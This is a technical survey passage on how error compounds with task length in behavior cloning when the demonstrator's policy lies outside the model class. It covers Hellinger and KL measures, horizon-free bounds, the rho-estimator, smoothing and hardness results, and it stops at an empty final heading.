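# Compounding error in behavior cloning when the human policy lies outside the model class

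## Imitation learning, its error measures, and what misspecification means

Imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods that teach a system a skill from recordings of someone who already has it. The most common method, behavior cloning, trains a model to predict what the person does next in each recorded situation, then has the model carry out its own predictions. Engineers use it for robot arms and self-driving cars, and language-model pre-training applies the same procedure to text. Much of the theory assumes that some setting of the model's parameters would reproduce the person's behavior exactly, so that with enough recordings the model can match it as closely as desired. When that assumption fails, some error remains no matter how much data there is, and it can grow with the length of the task.

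Drone recordings of highway traffic, made to study how people drive, lack the cars' indicator lights, which the drivers could see (Etesami and Geiger, 2020, *Causal Transfer for Imitation Learning and Decision Making under Sensor-shift*). *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) works through a toy version with the tail light of the car in front. The traffic situation, the light and the driver's choice of acceleration each take one of two values. The right choice depends on both the situation and the light, and the human driver, who sees both, always earns the full reward of 1. The light is on half the time whatever the situation, so in recordings that omit it, drivers in the same situation seem to choose at random, half one way and half the other. A model that learns this pattern perfectly also chooses at random and earns 0.5 on average,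 and more recordings would not improve its reward.

### Policies, trajectories and log loss

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, or situation. The demonstrator is the person who supplies the recordings. Many papers call the demonstrator the "expert", even when nobody assumes that the person is good at the task. The imitator is the learned policy acting on its own. A task lasts H steps, where H is the horizon. A trajectory is one full run, including all its states and actions. Because the world and the policy can both be random, each policy produces a probability distribution over trajectories.

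The model class is the set of policies that the learner can output, such as all the policies a given neural network can express with different weights. If the demonstrator's policy belongs to that set, the problem is realizable, or well-specified. Otherwise it is misspecified. Guarantees for likelihood-based imitation typically concern the realizable case, according to *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026).

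Behavior cloning usually scores predictions by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the demonstrator's action. If the model gave braking a probability of 0.8, its loss is 0.22 when the driver brakes and 1.61 when the driver does not. Training looks for the policy in the class with the lowest total loss over all steps of all recordings. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, observe that this amounts to maximum likelihood on whole trajectories. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the world's state-transition probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum of separate terms for each. The transition terms are the same for every candidate policy and don't affect which one has the lowest loss. The learner can therefore fit the distribution over full trajectories without knowing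 how the world responds to actions.

For text, the state is the prompt plus every token (a word or a piece of one) so far. The action is the next token, which the environment appends to the state. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) uses this reading to treat next-token prediction with log loss as a special case of behavior cloning. Whoever wrote the training text is the demonstrator, and the horizon is the length of the text. The state contains the entire history, a convenient property that many physical tasks lack.

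A model can predict recorded actions well and still perform poorly when it acts. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the example of a slightly misaligned grasp. The robot then sees a view that may not appear in the demonstrations, in which case the training data don't show what to do next. A useful error measure therefore has to compare what happens over the whole task when the demonstrator acts with what happens when the imitator acts.

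### Measuring the distance between two policies

Suppose that at a certain kind of junction the demonstrator stops with probability 0.9 and the imitator with probability 0.8, independently each time. The literature repeatedly uses three measures of the gap between them.

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Here that event is "stops", and the distance is 0.1.

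The squared Hellinger distance between two distributions is the sum, over all outcomes, of the squared difference between the square roots of their probabilities. For the distributions (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2), it is (√0.9 − √0.8)² + (√0.1 − √0.2)² ≈ 0.020. In this convention, the distance ranges from 0 to 2.

KL divergence is the average log ratio of the demonstrator's and imitator's action probabilities. Forward KL puts the demonstrator's probabilities in the numerator and averages over the demonstrator's behavior, which gives 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.037. Reverse KL swaps the demonstrator and imitator, which gives about 0.044.

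The same formulas apply to whole trajectories. On a route with ten such junctions the imitator is no worse at any single one, yet all the distances are larger:

| Measure | Range | One junction | Ten junctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0 to 1 | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| Squared Hellinger | 0 to 2 | 0.020 | 0.19 |
| Forward KL | 0 to infinity | 0.037 | 0.37 |
| Reverse KL | 0 to infinity | 0.044 | 0.44 |

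KL has no upper limit, which matters a good deal under misspecification. Suppose a driver waves another car through at one junction in a thousand, and the imitator cannot wave. Total variation and squared Hellinger distance are both about 0.001, but forward KL is infinite because the imitator gives probability zero to something the driver sometimes does. Rohatgi and colleagues measure misspecification in squared Hellinger distance partly for this reason.

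Log loss, however, corresponds to forward KL. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) states that a policy's expected log loss minus the lowest expected log loss in the class equals its forward KL on trajectories minus the lowest forward KL in the class, provided these quantities are finite. With unlimited data and perfect training, behavior cloning thus outputs the policy in the class with the smallest forward KL. In the realizable case, that policy is the demonstrator's own, so its distance is zero by every measure. In the misspecified case, the policy closest in forward KL may differ from the one closest in Hellinger distance, and minimizing log loss selects the one closest in forward KL.

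### From distance to lost reward

Regret measures how much worse the imitator performs than the demonstrator, which is what people ultimately care about. It is the demonstrator's expected total reward minus the imitator's, under a reward function that scores each step and that the learner never sees. Because the reward is unknown, it is natural to consider the worst-case regret, which is the largest regret under any reward function whose total always lies between 0 and 1. Rohatgi and colleagues, following an observation of Foster and colleagues, show that when the state records the history, the worst-case regret equals the total variation distance between the demonstrator's and the imitator's trajectory distributions.

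For any reward function, the regret is at most the total variation distance between the demonstrator's and the imitator's trajectory distributions, because the expectation of a quantity between 0 and 1 cannot differ by more than that distance. If the state records the history, some reward function attains this bound. It gives a reward of 1 at the last step of every trajectory that is more probable under the demonstrator than under the imitator, and 0 otherwise. The regret is then the difference between the two probabilities of this set of trajectories, which is the largest such difference for any set and therefore equals the total variation distance. If the state does not record the history, a reward may be unable to single out these trajectories, since it depends only on the current state and action, and total variation is only an upper bound.

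On the ten-junction route, the collection consists of all runs with at least nine stops. The demonstrator produces such a run with probability 0.736 and the imitator with probability 0.376, and the difference is the 0.36 in the table. In the tail-light example, the actual reward is already the worst one, because the driver earns 1 and the clone earns 0.5, a gap equal to the total variation distance of 0.5 between them.

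Published growth rates differ partly because papers scale rewards differently. Much of the older literature allows a reward of up to 1 at every step, so the total can reach H and the worst-case regret is up to H times as large as when the total is capped at 1.

A worst case over all rewards can also overstate the harm. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may be too pessimistic when the reward has a known structure, and a variant of the highway example in Zhang and colleagues shows how. If the tail light influences the driver's choice but does not itself affect the reward, the plain clone earns as much as the driver in expectation, even though it ignores the light and its trajectories differ from the driver's.

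The theory mostly uses squared Hellinger distance, although total variation has the more direct meaning. The squared total variation distance never exceeds the squared Hellinger distance, so a bound of 0.01 on the latter limits the worst-case regret to 0.1. In the realizable case, the estimation error can also shrink in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of recorded trajectories, if it is measured in squared Hellinger distance, but not in general if it is measured in total variation. When both policies are deterministic, meaning that each always takes the same action in the same state, total variation is the probability that the imitator's choice would differ from the demonstrator's at least once along the demonstrator's run, and squared Hellinger distance is twice that probability. *Learning When to Stop* (2026), a paper on imitators that can halt in unfamiliar conditions, bases its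 definition of misspecification on this probability.

### Where the error comes from

*Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) divides the gap between demonstrator and imitator into three parts. Optimization error arises when training fails to find the best policy in the model class, for example because the search settles in a poor local solution. Finite-sample error comes from having too few demonstrations. Misspecification error arises because the class does not contain the demonstrator's policy. Better training reduces optimization error and more demonstrations reduce finite-sample error, but neither would have helped the highway clone, whose entire loss of 0.5 is misspecification error.

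A human policy can fall outside the model class for several reasons. People act on information that the model never receives. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) gives the example of human drivers, who hear horns and screeching tires, while a car with only cameras or lidar (laser ranging) does not. People also remember more, so their next action may depend on a long history while the model's depends only on the current state. Human bodies differ from robots' bodies, so a humanoid robot cannot reproduce every human movement. The model may also have too little capacity to reproduce the behavior, as when a small language model is trained to imitate a large one.

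Engineering can close some of these gaps. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues use hand gestures at intersections as their example of a cue that human drivers can read and automated vehicles may miss. *When Stopping Fails* (2026), a paper on how automated vehicles deal with people in authority, describes continuing failures to obey police gestures, but also cites an independent review that found that certain commercial robotaxis can respond to them. A better sensor or a larger network changes the model class, and the same driver's policy may then lie closer to it.

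Changing the demonstrator can also help. In *LEAD* (2025), Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues trained a driving model in the CARLA simulator on demonstrations from a rule-based program that knew the exact position and speed of every vehicle, including those the model's sensors could not detect. They then restricted the program to roughly what the sensors could detect, made it more cautious where perception is hard, collected a dataset of the same size and retrained the same model. The program drove as well as before. The model's driving score, which combines route completion with penalties for infractions, rose from 22.5 to 34.1 on routes of about two kilometers, but only from 83.6 to 84.9 on routes of about 150 meters. The new program also left wider safety margins, so some of the gain may come from driving that leaves more room for the model's errors, and not from a smaller gap in information.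 Even so, with the model and the amount of data fixed, the experiment shows how much performance can depend on whether the model is able to imitate the program.

### The agnostic guarantee

The error floor is the distance between the demonstrator and the best policy in the model class. No learner that outputs a policy from the class can get below it. A guarantee is agnostic if it does not assume that the floor is zero, and Rohatgi and colleagues state the form that such a guarantee takes:

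squared Hellinger distance (imitator, demonstrator) ≤ C_apx × error floor + statistical term

Both distances are squared Hellinger distances between trajectory distributions, and the bound should hold with high probability over the draw of the recordings. The statistical term shrinks to zero as the number of recordings n grows. For a finite class of N policies, it should ideally be about log(N/δ)/n, where δ is the permitted chance that the bound fails. With a million policies, 10,000 recordings and a 1% chance of failure, that is roughly 0.002.

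The approximation factor, C_apx, is at least 1. If it equals 1, unlimited data would make the imitator as close to the demonstrator as the class allows. If it is larger, the guarantee only bounds the error by C_apx times the floor, even with unlimited data. For example, a floor of 0.02 and a factor of 100 give a bound of 2, which is the largest possible squared Hellinger distance, so the guarantee gives no information. The effect on reward is milder because worst-case regret scales with the square root of the bound, so raising the factor from 1 to 4 only doubles the floor's contribution.

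The floor is also a distance between whole trajectories, so it too can grow with the horizon. If the driver stops with probability 0.9 and the closest the class can come is 0.8, the floor is 0.02 for one junction, 0.19 for ten and 1.27 for a hundred. For a related reason, Rohatgi and colleagues doubt that this kind of guarantee suits language-model pre-training, because the floor there may already be large and a bound that is a multiple of it would be uninformative.

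Espinosa-Dice and colleagues write that a better algorithm cannot improve misspecification error. This is true of the floor, but the factor multiplying it depends on the algorithm and can grow with the horizon for ordinary log-loss behavior cloning. When the model class contains the demonstrator, the floor is zero, so the factor has no effect.

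## How errors accumulate when the model class contains the human policy

Even when the model class contains the demonstrator's policy, limited data and imperfect training can leave some error, and the resulting loss in performance can grow with the length of the task, or horizon. In the classical analysis, this loss grows with the square of the horizon. In a newer analysis, it does not depend on the horizon, under conditions that many practical systems meet at least roughly.

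### The quadratic bound

Suppose that the demonstrator is deterministic, that each step gives a reward between 0 and 1, and that the imitator would choose a different action at a fraction e of the steps in the demonstrator's own runs. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a regret bound that grows with the square of the horizon, H. Until its first disagreement, the imitator behaves exactly as the demonstrator would, so the chance of at least one disagreement in H steps is at most eH. At worst, a disagreement loses all the reward in the run, which is at most H. The regret is therefore at most eH², and it can never exceed H.

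Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, describe a case in which the loss grows quadratically with the number of steps, H. The demonstrator earns a reward of 1 at every step, and any other action leads to a bad state with no reward and no way out. An imitator that slips with probability e at each step makes its first slip at step t with probability e(1 − e)^(t−1), and then loses the H − t + 1 rewards from that step onward. With e = 0.0001, the expected loss is 0.50 over 100 steps and 48 over 1,000 steps, so the imitator loses almost a hundred times as much reward on a task ten times as long. If each slip lost only that step's reward, the expected losses would be 0.01 and 0.1.

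These losses are about half of eH², but the loss can reach eH² if all the errors come at the start. An imitator that errs at the first step in 10% of runs, and would agree with the demonstrator everywhere else, also has an average disagreement rate of 0.0001 over 1,000 steps. It loses 100, which is exactly eH².

### Why the quadratic bound overstates the loss

The quadratic bound converts a disagreement rate into a loss, but it doesn't give the rate that behavior cloning achieves with n recordings. For a class of N policies, the standard estimate of that rate is about log(N/δ)/n per step, where δ is again the permitted chance of failure. If R is the most reward a run can yield, combining the two results gives a regret of about R · H · log(N/δ)/n. Foster and colleagues point out that neither result can be improved in general, so it was natural to conclude that the combined bound couldn't be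 improved either.

However, the two results have different worst cases. Suppose one run in n begins in an unusual situation that lasts for the whole run. There is roughly a 37% chance that n recordings include no such run, and the imitator may then be wrong at every step when the situation occurs. That makes the disagreement rate 1/n per step, however long the task is. But the mistakes all fall in the same runs, so the chance that a run contains any mistake is also 1/n, not the H/n that the quadratic bound would allow.

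To produce a loss like the one in the bad-state example, the slips have to be spread over many runs, which makes them easy to detect. Ten thousand recordings of 1,000 steps each contain ten million actions. A fixed policy with a disagreement rate of 0.0001 would mismatch about a thousand of them, so training would select the correct policy instead. Rajaraman and colleagues note that on the example Ross and Bagnell used to show that their bound was tight, behavior cloning has zero regret after a single recorded run.

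### A guarantee for whole trajectories

Foster and colleagues turn this intuition into a theorem by treating each recorded run as a single observation. Since minimizing log loss is maximum likelihood on trajectories, a classical result applies. With probability at least 1 − δ,

squared Hellinger distance (imitator, demonstrator) ≤ 2 log(N/δ)/n

The proof compares the demonstrator's policy with a rival policy from the class. Let D be the squared Hellinger distance between their trajectory distributions. For each recorded run, the proof divides the run's probability under the rival by its probability under the demonstrator, then takes the square root. The environment's transition probabilities cancel in this ratio. The square root has mean 1 − D/2 over the demonstrator's runs, so the product of the square roots over n independent runs has mean (1 − D/2)^n, which is at most exp(−nD/2).

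The rival fits the recordings at least as well as the demonstrator's policy only if this product is 1 or more. By Markov's inequality, the probability of that is at most the product's average. Adding up these bounds over all N policies shows that the chance that some rival at distance D or more fits at least as well as the demonstrator's policy is at most N · exp(−nD/2). This bound equals δ when D is 2 log(N/δ)/n.

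With a million policies, δ = 0.01 and 10,000 recordings, the bound is 2 × 18.4/10,000, or about 0.0037. It is the same for runs of ten steps and runs of ten thousand.

For a deterministic demonstrator, Foster and colleagues show that the regret is at most 4R times the squared Hellinger distance, or about 0.015 in this example if R is 1. The older calculation with 1,000 steps gives a bound of about 1.8, more than the total reward available. The proof by Foster and colleagues uses the probability that the two policies ever choose different actions during a run. This probability is the same whether the demonstrator or the imitator is acting, because the runs coincide until the first disagreement. Errors measured on the demonstrator's states therefore carry over to the imitator's states without a factor of H.

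Minimizing the number of mismatched actions gives the same rate as minimizing log loss if the demonstrator and every policy in the class are deterministic and training removes every mismatch. But it is more sensitive to imperfect training. If training leaves an avoidable mismatch rate of ε per step, the regret can reach about RHε, whereas an excess log loss of ε per run adds only about Rε.

Many demonstrators are not deterministic, and the guarantee for them is weaker. In the example, total variation distance limits the regret to √0.0037, or about 0.06, and in general the regret shrinks with the square root of the number of recordings. The table gives the rates that Foster and colleagues derive, without constants. M is the largest number of different rules that the class contains for any one step.

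| Demonstrator and model class | Total reward at most 1 | Reward up to 1 at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic, parameters shared across steps | log N / n | H log N / n |
| Deterministic, separate rule for each step | H log M / n | H² log M / n |
| Random, parameters shared across steps | √(log N / n) | H √(log N / n) |

When there is a reward at each step and the demonstrator's policy is stochastic, doubling the horizon H quadruples the number of demonstrations needed to keep the total loss fixed. Foster and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this quadratic growth in general. The number needed grows only in proportion to H if no single action changes the demonstrator's expected future reward by more than a constant independent of H.

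### Model classes that grow with the horizon

The bound can still depend on H through N, the size of the class. For example, in a task with 100 states and four actions, log N is about 139 if the policy uses the same table of actions at every step, and 10,000 recordings give a squared Hellinger bound of about 0.03. If the policy has a separate table for each of 1,000 steps, log N is about 139,000 and the bound is about 28, far above the maximum possible value of 2. Language models are closer to the first case, since a transformer applies the same weights at every position.

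Rajaraman and colleagues show that the growth in the second case is unavoidable. They study tasks with S states in which the demonstrator may follow a different rule at every step. Behavior cloning copies the demonstrator at every state and step the recordings cover, so it makes mistakes only at state-step pairs that are missing. With n recordings, these pairs make up at most about S/n of the demonstrator's steps, so the quadratic bound gives a regret of about SH²/n.

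Their lower bound matches this rate for every algorithm. In the construction, after the demonstrator's action the next state is a fresh random draw, usually one common state and occasionally one of many rare ones. Any other action in a rare state leads permanently to a bad state with no reward. Each rare state has probability 1/(n + 1), so at any step the recordings miss a good share of them. Letting the learner query the demonstrator while it acts doesn't improve the rate, because a learner that takes a different action lands in the bad state and learns nothing more during that run.

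Knowing how the world responds to actions does help. For a deterministic demonstrator, Rajaraman and colleagues give an algorithm that copies the demonstrator in familiar states. In other states, it chooses actions to match how often the demonstrator visits each state and takes each action there, as estimated from held-out recordings. Its regret is at most about SH^1.5/n. With 100 states (S), 100 steps (H) and 100,000 recordings (n), that is about 1, compared with 10 for behavior cloning, ignoring constants. No algorithm can do better than about SH/n, or 0.1 in this example.

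### Experiments with copyable demonstrators

Foster and colleagues tested the horizon-free prediction with neural networks as demonstrators. The imitators started from new random weights but had the same architecture, so the model class contained the demonstrator's policy. The researchers scaled rewards so that the demonstrator's average total reward was at most 1 at every horizon.

In Walker2d, a simulation in which a stick figure learns to walk, regret stayed roughly constant as the horizon rose from 50 to 500 steps. In the Atari game Beamrider, regret fell slightly, perhaps because longer runs contain more examples of the same behavior. Beamrider is the cleaner test because it has only nine possible actions, while Walker2d's actions are continuous. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) cites a result that a learner trained with log loss cannot in general imitate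 a deterministic demonstrator when actions are continuous and the environment is deterministic.

In the text experiment, a small GPT-2-style transformer had to close every open bracket in a string in the right order. Here, by contrast, regret increased with the number of symbols the model had to produce, even though it used the same weights at every position. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the task, since longer strings require a more complex policy. A measure of the size of the demonstrator network's weights, which is a rough proxy for complexity, also grew with H. In a simple driving game, both regret and this measure grew only mildly. This fits their explanation, although a proxy measured on two tasks is modest evidence. The text experiment also shows that sharing parameters is not enough to keep regret from growing if longer tasks are harder to represent.

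### When interaction with the demonstrator helps

Foster and colleagues prove that in the realizable case, interacting with the demonstrator cannot improve the rate for some policy classes. The algorithm DAgger interacts by letting the imitator act and asking the demonstrator what to do in the states it reaches, which would seem useful if compounding error came mainly from unfamiliar states. Their counterexample has two states, two actions and two candidate policies, and one wrong action reduces the total reward by at most 1 if the demonstrator takes over afterwards. Every algorithm, interactive or not, can still have a regret proportional to H/n, because the unusual situation arises in one run in n and a learner that interacts for n runs is no more likely to encounter it than one that studies n recordings.

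Interaction can still help with particular classes. If each step has its own rule and mistakes can be corrected with little loss, interaction can reduce the quadratic growth to linear. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step task in which the demonstrator's first action is very hard to imitate but the second can repair any mistake. An interactive learner only has to learn the repair, while a learner that has only recordings and must output a policy from the class needs many recordings to imitate the first action. They call the example somewhat contrived.

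The comparison also depends on how we measure the demonstrator's effort. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) counts individual labeled states instead of whole trajectories, and proves that by this measure, a version of DAgger that collects one label per round can beat behavior cloning when mistakes are easy to recover from.

Behavior cloning is also limited when the demonstrator makes mistakes. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that at each step the demonstrator follows a good policy with probability 1 − η and otherwise acts according to some noise distribution. The learner tries to match the good policy. When η is at least about 1/H, the number of recordings needed can grow exponentially with H. With 5% noise, only about 0.6% of 100-step recordings and 0.004% of 200-step recordings are free of it. If the learner knows the noise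 distribution and can ask the same noisy demonstrator what to do in states the learner itself reaches, a number of rounds proportional to H² is enough. The exponential growth is compatible with the horizon-free guarantee, because that guarantee concerns closeness to the demonstrator as recorded, mistakes included.

### Where the proof needs the demonstrator in the class

The conversion from Hellinger distance to regret holds for any imitator, whether or not the class contains the demonstrator's policy. The proof uses realizability earlier, when it compares likelihoods. Maximum likelihood selects the policy in the class that fits the recordings best, so if the class contains the demonstrator's policy, the selected policy fits at least as well. The proof then shows that a policy far from the demonstrator's in Hellinger distance is very unlikely to fit that well.

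If the class does not contain the demonstrator's policy, the selected policy only has to fit better than the others in the class. The ratio must then have the probability under the closest available policy in its denominator, while the average is still over the demonstrator's runs. The average of the ratio's square root can exceed 1, and it is infinite if the demonstrator sometimes does something that the rival policy allows but the closest policy gives zero probability. More recordings no longer ensure that a distant rival is ruled out.

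## How far learning from recorded demonstrations alone can reduce the horizon factor

When no policy in the class matches the demonstrator, behavior cloning with log loss can multiply the error floor by a factor proportional to the horizon, H. The recordings contain enough information to keep that factor constant as H grows, but the methods that achieve this need too much computation for large model classes. Methods that need less computation fix other weaknesses of log loss but don't remove the factor of H.

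### Comparing policies in pairs

Rohatgi and colleagues show that the rho-estimator, which statisticians developed for fitting distributions with imperfect models, avoids the growth with H. It holds a contest between every pair of policies in the class. For each recorded run, let x be the probability that a policy gives to the run's actions, divided by the probability that a rival policy gives them. The policy's penalty for that run is

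τ(x) = (1 − √x) / (1 + √x)

The penalty is 0 if the two probabilities are equal, 1/3 if the rival's is four times as high, and −1/3 if the rival's is a quarter as high. It always lies between −1 and 1. For each policy, the method adds up the penalties over all recordings against each rival and takes the largest total. It outputs the policy for which this largest total is smallest. As with log loss, the learner doesn't need to know how the world responds to actions.

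Suppose a driver waves another car through at a blocked junction in one run in a thousand. One run in ten includes a merge, where the driver always yields. Policy A copies the driver exactly except that it cannot wave. Policy B waves correctly but yields at merges only a quarter of the time. A is closer to the driver, with a squared Hellinger distance of 0.002 compared with 0.1 for B. Ten thousand recordings contain about ten waves, and a single one gives A an infinite log loss, so log loss selects B. When the rho-estimator compares A with B, it gives A a penalty of 1 for each of the ten waves and −1/3 for each of about a thousand merges. The total is about −323, so it selects A.

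The method is robust because the penalty is bounded. A run that a policy cannot produce adds at most one point to its penalty, so a few rare runs cannot outweigh many common ones. The average penalty over the recordings also settles near its expected value, however small the probabilities that the policies assign. Rohatgi and colleagues show that if the rival is the demonstrator's own policy, the expected penalty lies between 3/8 and 4 times the squared Hellinger distance, so a low expected penalty implies a small distance.

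The resulting guarantee has a statistical term of the same order as the one for log loss in the realizable case, and an approximation factor C_apx that does not depend on the horizon. Rohatgi and colleagues do not give a value for C_apx. They also analyze a simpler variant that compares each candidate policy only with the demonstrator's, and tracking the constants through that proof gives a factor of about 22. With that factor, the guarantee is uninformative once the floor exceeds about 0.09.

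For a finite class, the computing time grows with the square of the number of policies, because the learner must score every pair of policies on every recording. A million policies make about half a trillion pairs, and neural networks can express far more policies than that. Gradient descent avoids listing the policies, but it would have to search for a good policy and its worst rival at the same time. A penalty of −log x would avoid this joint search, because it splits into one part that depends only on the policy and another that depends only on the rival. The worst rival would then be the same for every policy, and the learner would only need to minimize ordinary log loss. The bounded penalty does not split this way, so the learner must still search for rivals.

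Espinosa-Dice and colleagues propose a different pairwise method, Scheffé Tournament Imitation Learning (STILE), which compares how often policies visit each state and take each action there. For each pair of policies, STILE constructs a test function that equals 1 on the state-action pairs that one policy produces more often than the other and −1 elsewhere. It then computes the average of every test function under each policy and in the demonstrator's recorded data, and outputs the policy whose largest gap from the demonstrator's averages is smallest. Computing a policy's averages requires knowing how the environment responds to actions. This is easy for text, where the environment only appends the chosen token, but driving would require an accurate simulator.

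Apart from sampling error, the chosen policy is at most three times as far from the demonstrator as P, the closest policy in the class. The chosen policy's largest gap from the recordings is no larger than P's. On the test function that separates the two policies, each policy's gap from the demonstrator is therefore at most P's distance from the demonstrator, so the two policies differ by at most twice that distance. Adding the distance from P to the demonstrator gives the factor of three.

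This factor of 3 is not directly comparable with C_apx, because it multiplies a difference in visit frequencies, whereas C_apx multiplies a squared Hellinger distance between whole runs. With a reward of up to 1 at each step, the regret still grows in proportion to the horizon. STILE also has to compare all pairs of policies, which Espinosa-Dice and colleagues consider infeasible for deep networks.

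### Repairing log loss

Rohatgi and colleagues bound the approximation factor of ordinary log loss by about H log W / δ, where W is the largest ratio between the demonstrator's probability for an action and the probability that any policy in the class gives it. This bound has two problems, which have separate fixes. Allowing a 1% chance of failure (δ = 0.01) multiplies the bound by 100, and W is infinite if any policy in the class gives zero probability to an action the demonstrator takes.

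The dependence on δ arises because a few unlikely recordings can decide the outcome. A single run that the best policy considers almost impossible can add H log W to its loss, enough to make training choose a much worse policy. Rohatgi and colleagues reduce this risk with a form of cross-validation:

1. Divide the recordings into equal folds. For δ = 0.01, sixteen are enough.
2. Train a separate policy with log loss on each of eight folds.
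3. Use the other eight folds to run the rho-estimator on these eight policies, and output the winner.

Each of the eight policies has at least an even chance of being good enough, so the chance that all of them fail is at most 1 in 256. The rho-estimator takes little compute at this stage because eight policies form only 28 pairs. However, each policy trains on only a sixteenth of the data, or 625 of 10,000 recordings, which increases the statistical term.

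Smoothing the loss fixes the problem of an infinite W. For each recorded action, the smoothed loss uses a weighted average of the policy's probability and the demonstrator's, with weight λ = 1/(H²n) on the demonstrator's. With H = 1,000 steps and n = 10,000 recordings, λ is 10⁻¹⁰. If the policy gives a recorded action zero probability, its loss on that action is then at most log(1/λ), or about 23, above the demonstrator's. The average appears only in the loss, so training still outputs a policy from the class.

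Smoothing requires the demonstrator's probability for every recorded action. A teacher model can provide these probabilities, so the method suits distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. Human demonstrations include only the actions, so the limit on W has to come from the model class. For example, a language model can compute a score for each token and assign it a probability proportional to the exponential of that score. If all scores lie between −5 and 5 and there are 50,000 tokens, log W is at most about 21.

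If the demonstrator's probabilities are available, the loss can use the average of the policy's and the demonstrator's probabilities for the whole run, which also removes the factor of H. A run that the policy cannot produce then adds at most log 2, or about 0.69, however long it is, whereas under step-by-step smoothing it can add 23 at every step. But the logarithm of this average does not split into separate terms for each step, and Rohatgi and colleagues do not expect to be able to minimize the loss efficiently in general.

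| Method | C_apx, without constants | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | H log W / δ | Finite W |
| Log loss with cross-validation | H log W | Finite W, several trained policies |
| Log loss smoothed at each step | H log(Hn) / δ | Demonstrator's probabilities |
| Log loss smoothed over whole runs | Constant | Demonstrator's probabilities, joint treatment of all steps |
| Rho-estimator | Constant | Search over pairs of policies |

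Cross-validation can also remove the 1/δ from step-by-step smoothing, but the smoothed loss may still be hard to minimize. It is well behaved as a function of the policy's probabilities but may not be as a function of the model's parameters. Rohatgi and colleagues know of no efficient way to minimize it, even for the simple linear models described below.

### The barrier for step-by-step learning

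Rohatgi and colleagues prove that a factor of order H is unavoidable for a broad family of learners that fit one step at a time. In their setting, the learner is given the environment and the demonstrator's exact policy, so there is no sampling error. It chooses a rule from the model class for each step in order, based only on the demonstrator's behavior up to that step and its own earlier choices. They construct a model class for which every such learner has, on some demonstrator, an expected squared Hellinger distance of order H times the floor.

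The theorem covers any method that minimizes a sum of per-step losses, if each step has its own parameters. Changing the per-step loss therefore cannot remove the horizon factor in the worst case. The theorem also covers some methods that query the demonstrator during training, if they fit the steps in order.

However, the floor in this construction is only 2^(−H). For 20 steps, that is about one in a million, and multiplying it by 20 gives an error of about 0.00002, too small to matter in most tasks. The proof leaves open whether a better per-step loss could avoid the growth when the floor is large enough to matter in practice. The evidence is stronger for ordinary log loss, because Rohatgi and colleagues have a separate example in which the factor grows with H at much larger floors. The theorem also does not apply directly to language models, because they share weights across positions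 and training therefore fits all steps jointly.

### Computational limits

Even a learner that treats the run as a whole faces a computational limit. Rohatgi and colleagues demonstrate this with autoregressive linear models, which resemble language models whose internal features are fixed. A known function maps each possible continuation of the text to a list of d numbers, and the model gives the next token a probability proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of those numbers. Training adjusts only the weights. Log loss is easy to minimize in this class, and minimizing it with cross-validation achieves a factor of order H in polynomial time if the weighted sums and the number of tokens are bounded.

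The hardness proof uses a problem from cryptography, learning parities with noise. Each example is a random string of bits with a label indicating whether the number of ones in certain secret positions is odd or even, but some labels are wrong. Cryptographers assume that no efficient algorithm can tell these examples from pure noise. Rohatgi and colleagues spread the secret signal over the H steps of a text, so that each token on its own looks almost random. An efficient imitation learner with a small enough approximation factor could then detect the signal, contradicting the assumption.

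When d is at least as large as H, the result rules out factors that grow more slowly than every fixed power of H, including a constant. It does not rule out a factor such as √H. The result holds even with two tokens, and even if the learner may output a policy outside the class, but it does not apply to a learner that receives the demonstrator's probabilities. Because it is a worst-case result, it doesn't show that ordinary text or driving data are this hard.

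Espinosa-Dice and colleagues cite a different limit, from Jia and colleagues (2024), on learners that can do more than study recordings. These learners can either query a simulator or ask how much reward any action would lead to if the demonstrator took over afterwards. For any class size up to 2^H, there are tasks in which they need a number of queries proportional to the class size to find a policy within 1/4 of optimal. Neither kind of access therefore makes the misspecified problem easy without further assumptions.

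Rohatgi and colleagues also give an algorithm that achieves an approximation factor below order H when there are only two tokens. It divides the text into blocks of K tokens and learns each block as a unit, with a constant approximation factor. Across all H/K blocks, the factor is of order H/K. Within a block, the algorithm replaces the linear models with a larger class for which the rho-estimator's min-max problem is tractable.

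For any fixed K, the running time is polynomial in H, but the exponent grows with K. With 1,000 steps, blocks of ten, an allowed statistical error of 0.1, and feature and weight vectors of length at most 1, the theorem would require about 10⁷³ recordings, even if the unspecified constant in the exponent were 1. The idea of grouping steps into blocks may be more useful than the algorithm. Rohatgi and colleagues compare it to tokenization, which also groups smaller units and so reduces the number of prediction steps.

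### Other measures of error

Rohatgi and colleagues leave open whether efficient tradeoffs of this kind exist for general model classes, and whether another measure of misspecification would suit language models better. *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* (2026) makes progress on the second question. It argues that the growth with H depends on the measure, and derives upper and lower bounds with both the error and the floor measured in forward KL, which log loss minimizes.

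*Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a result by Xu and colleagues (2026) that ordinary log loss has a constant approximation factor in forward KL, which equals 1 with unlimited data. But the floor in forward KL can be infinite even when the floor in squared Hellinger distance is small, and the statistical term in their bound grows with a bound on the probabilities. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* proves guarantees for reverse KL without an explicit factor of H, but these guarantees contain quantities that can grow with H. Neither paper removes the barrier for squared Hellinger distance.

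### Stopping before a deviation

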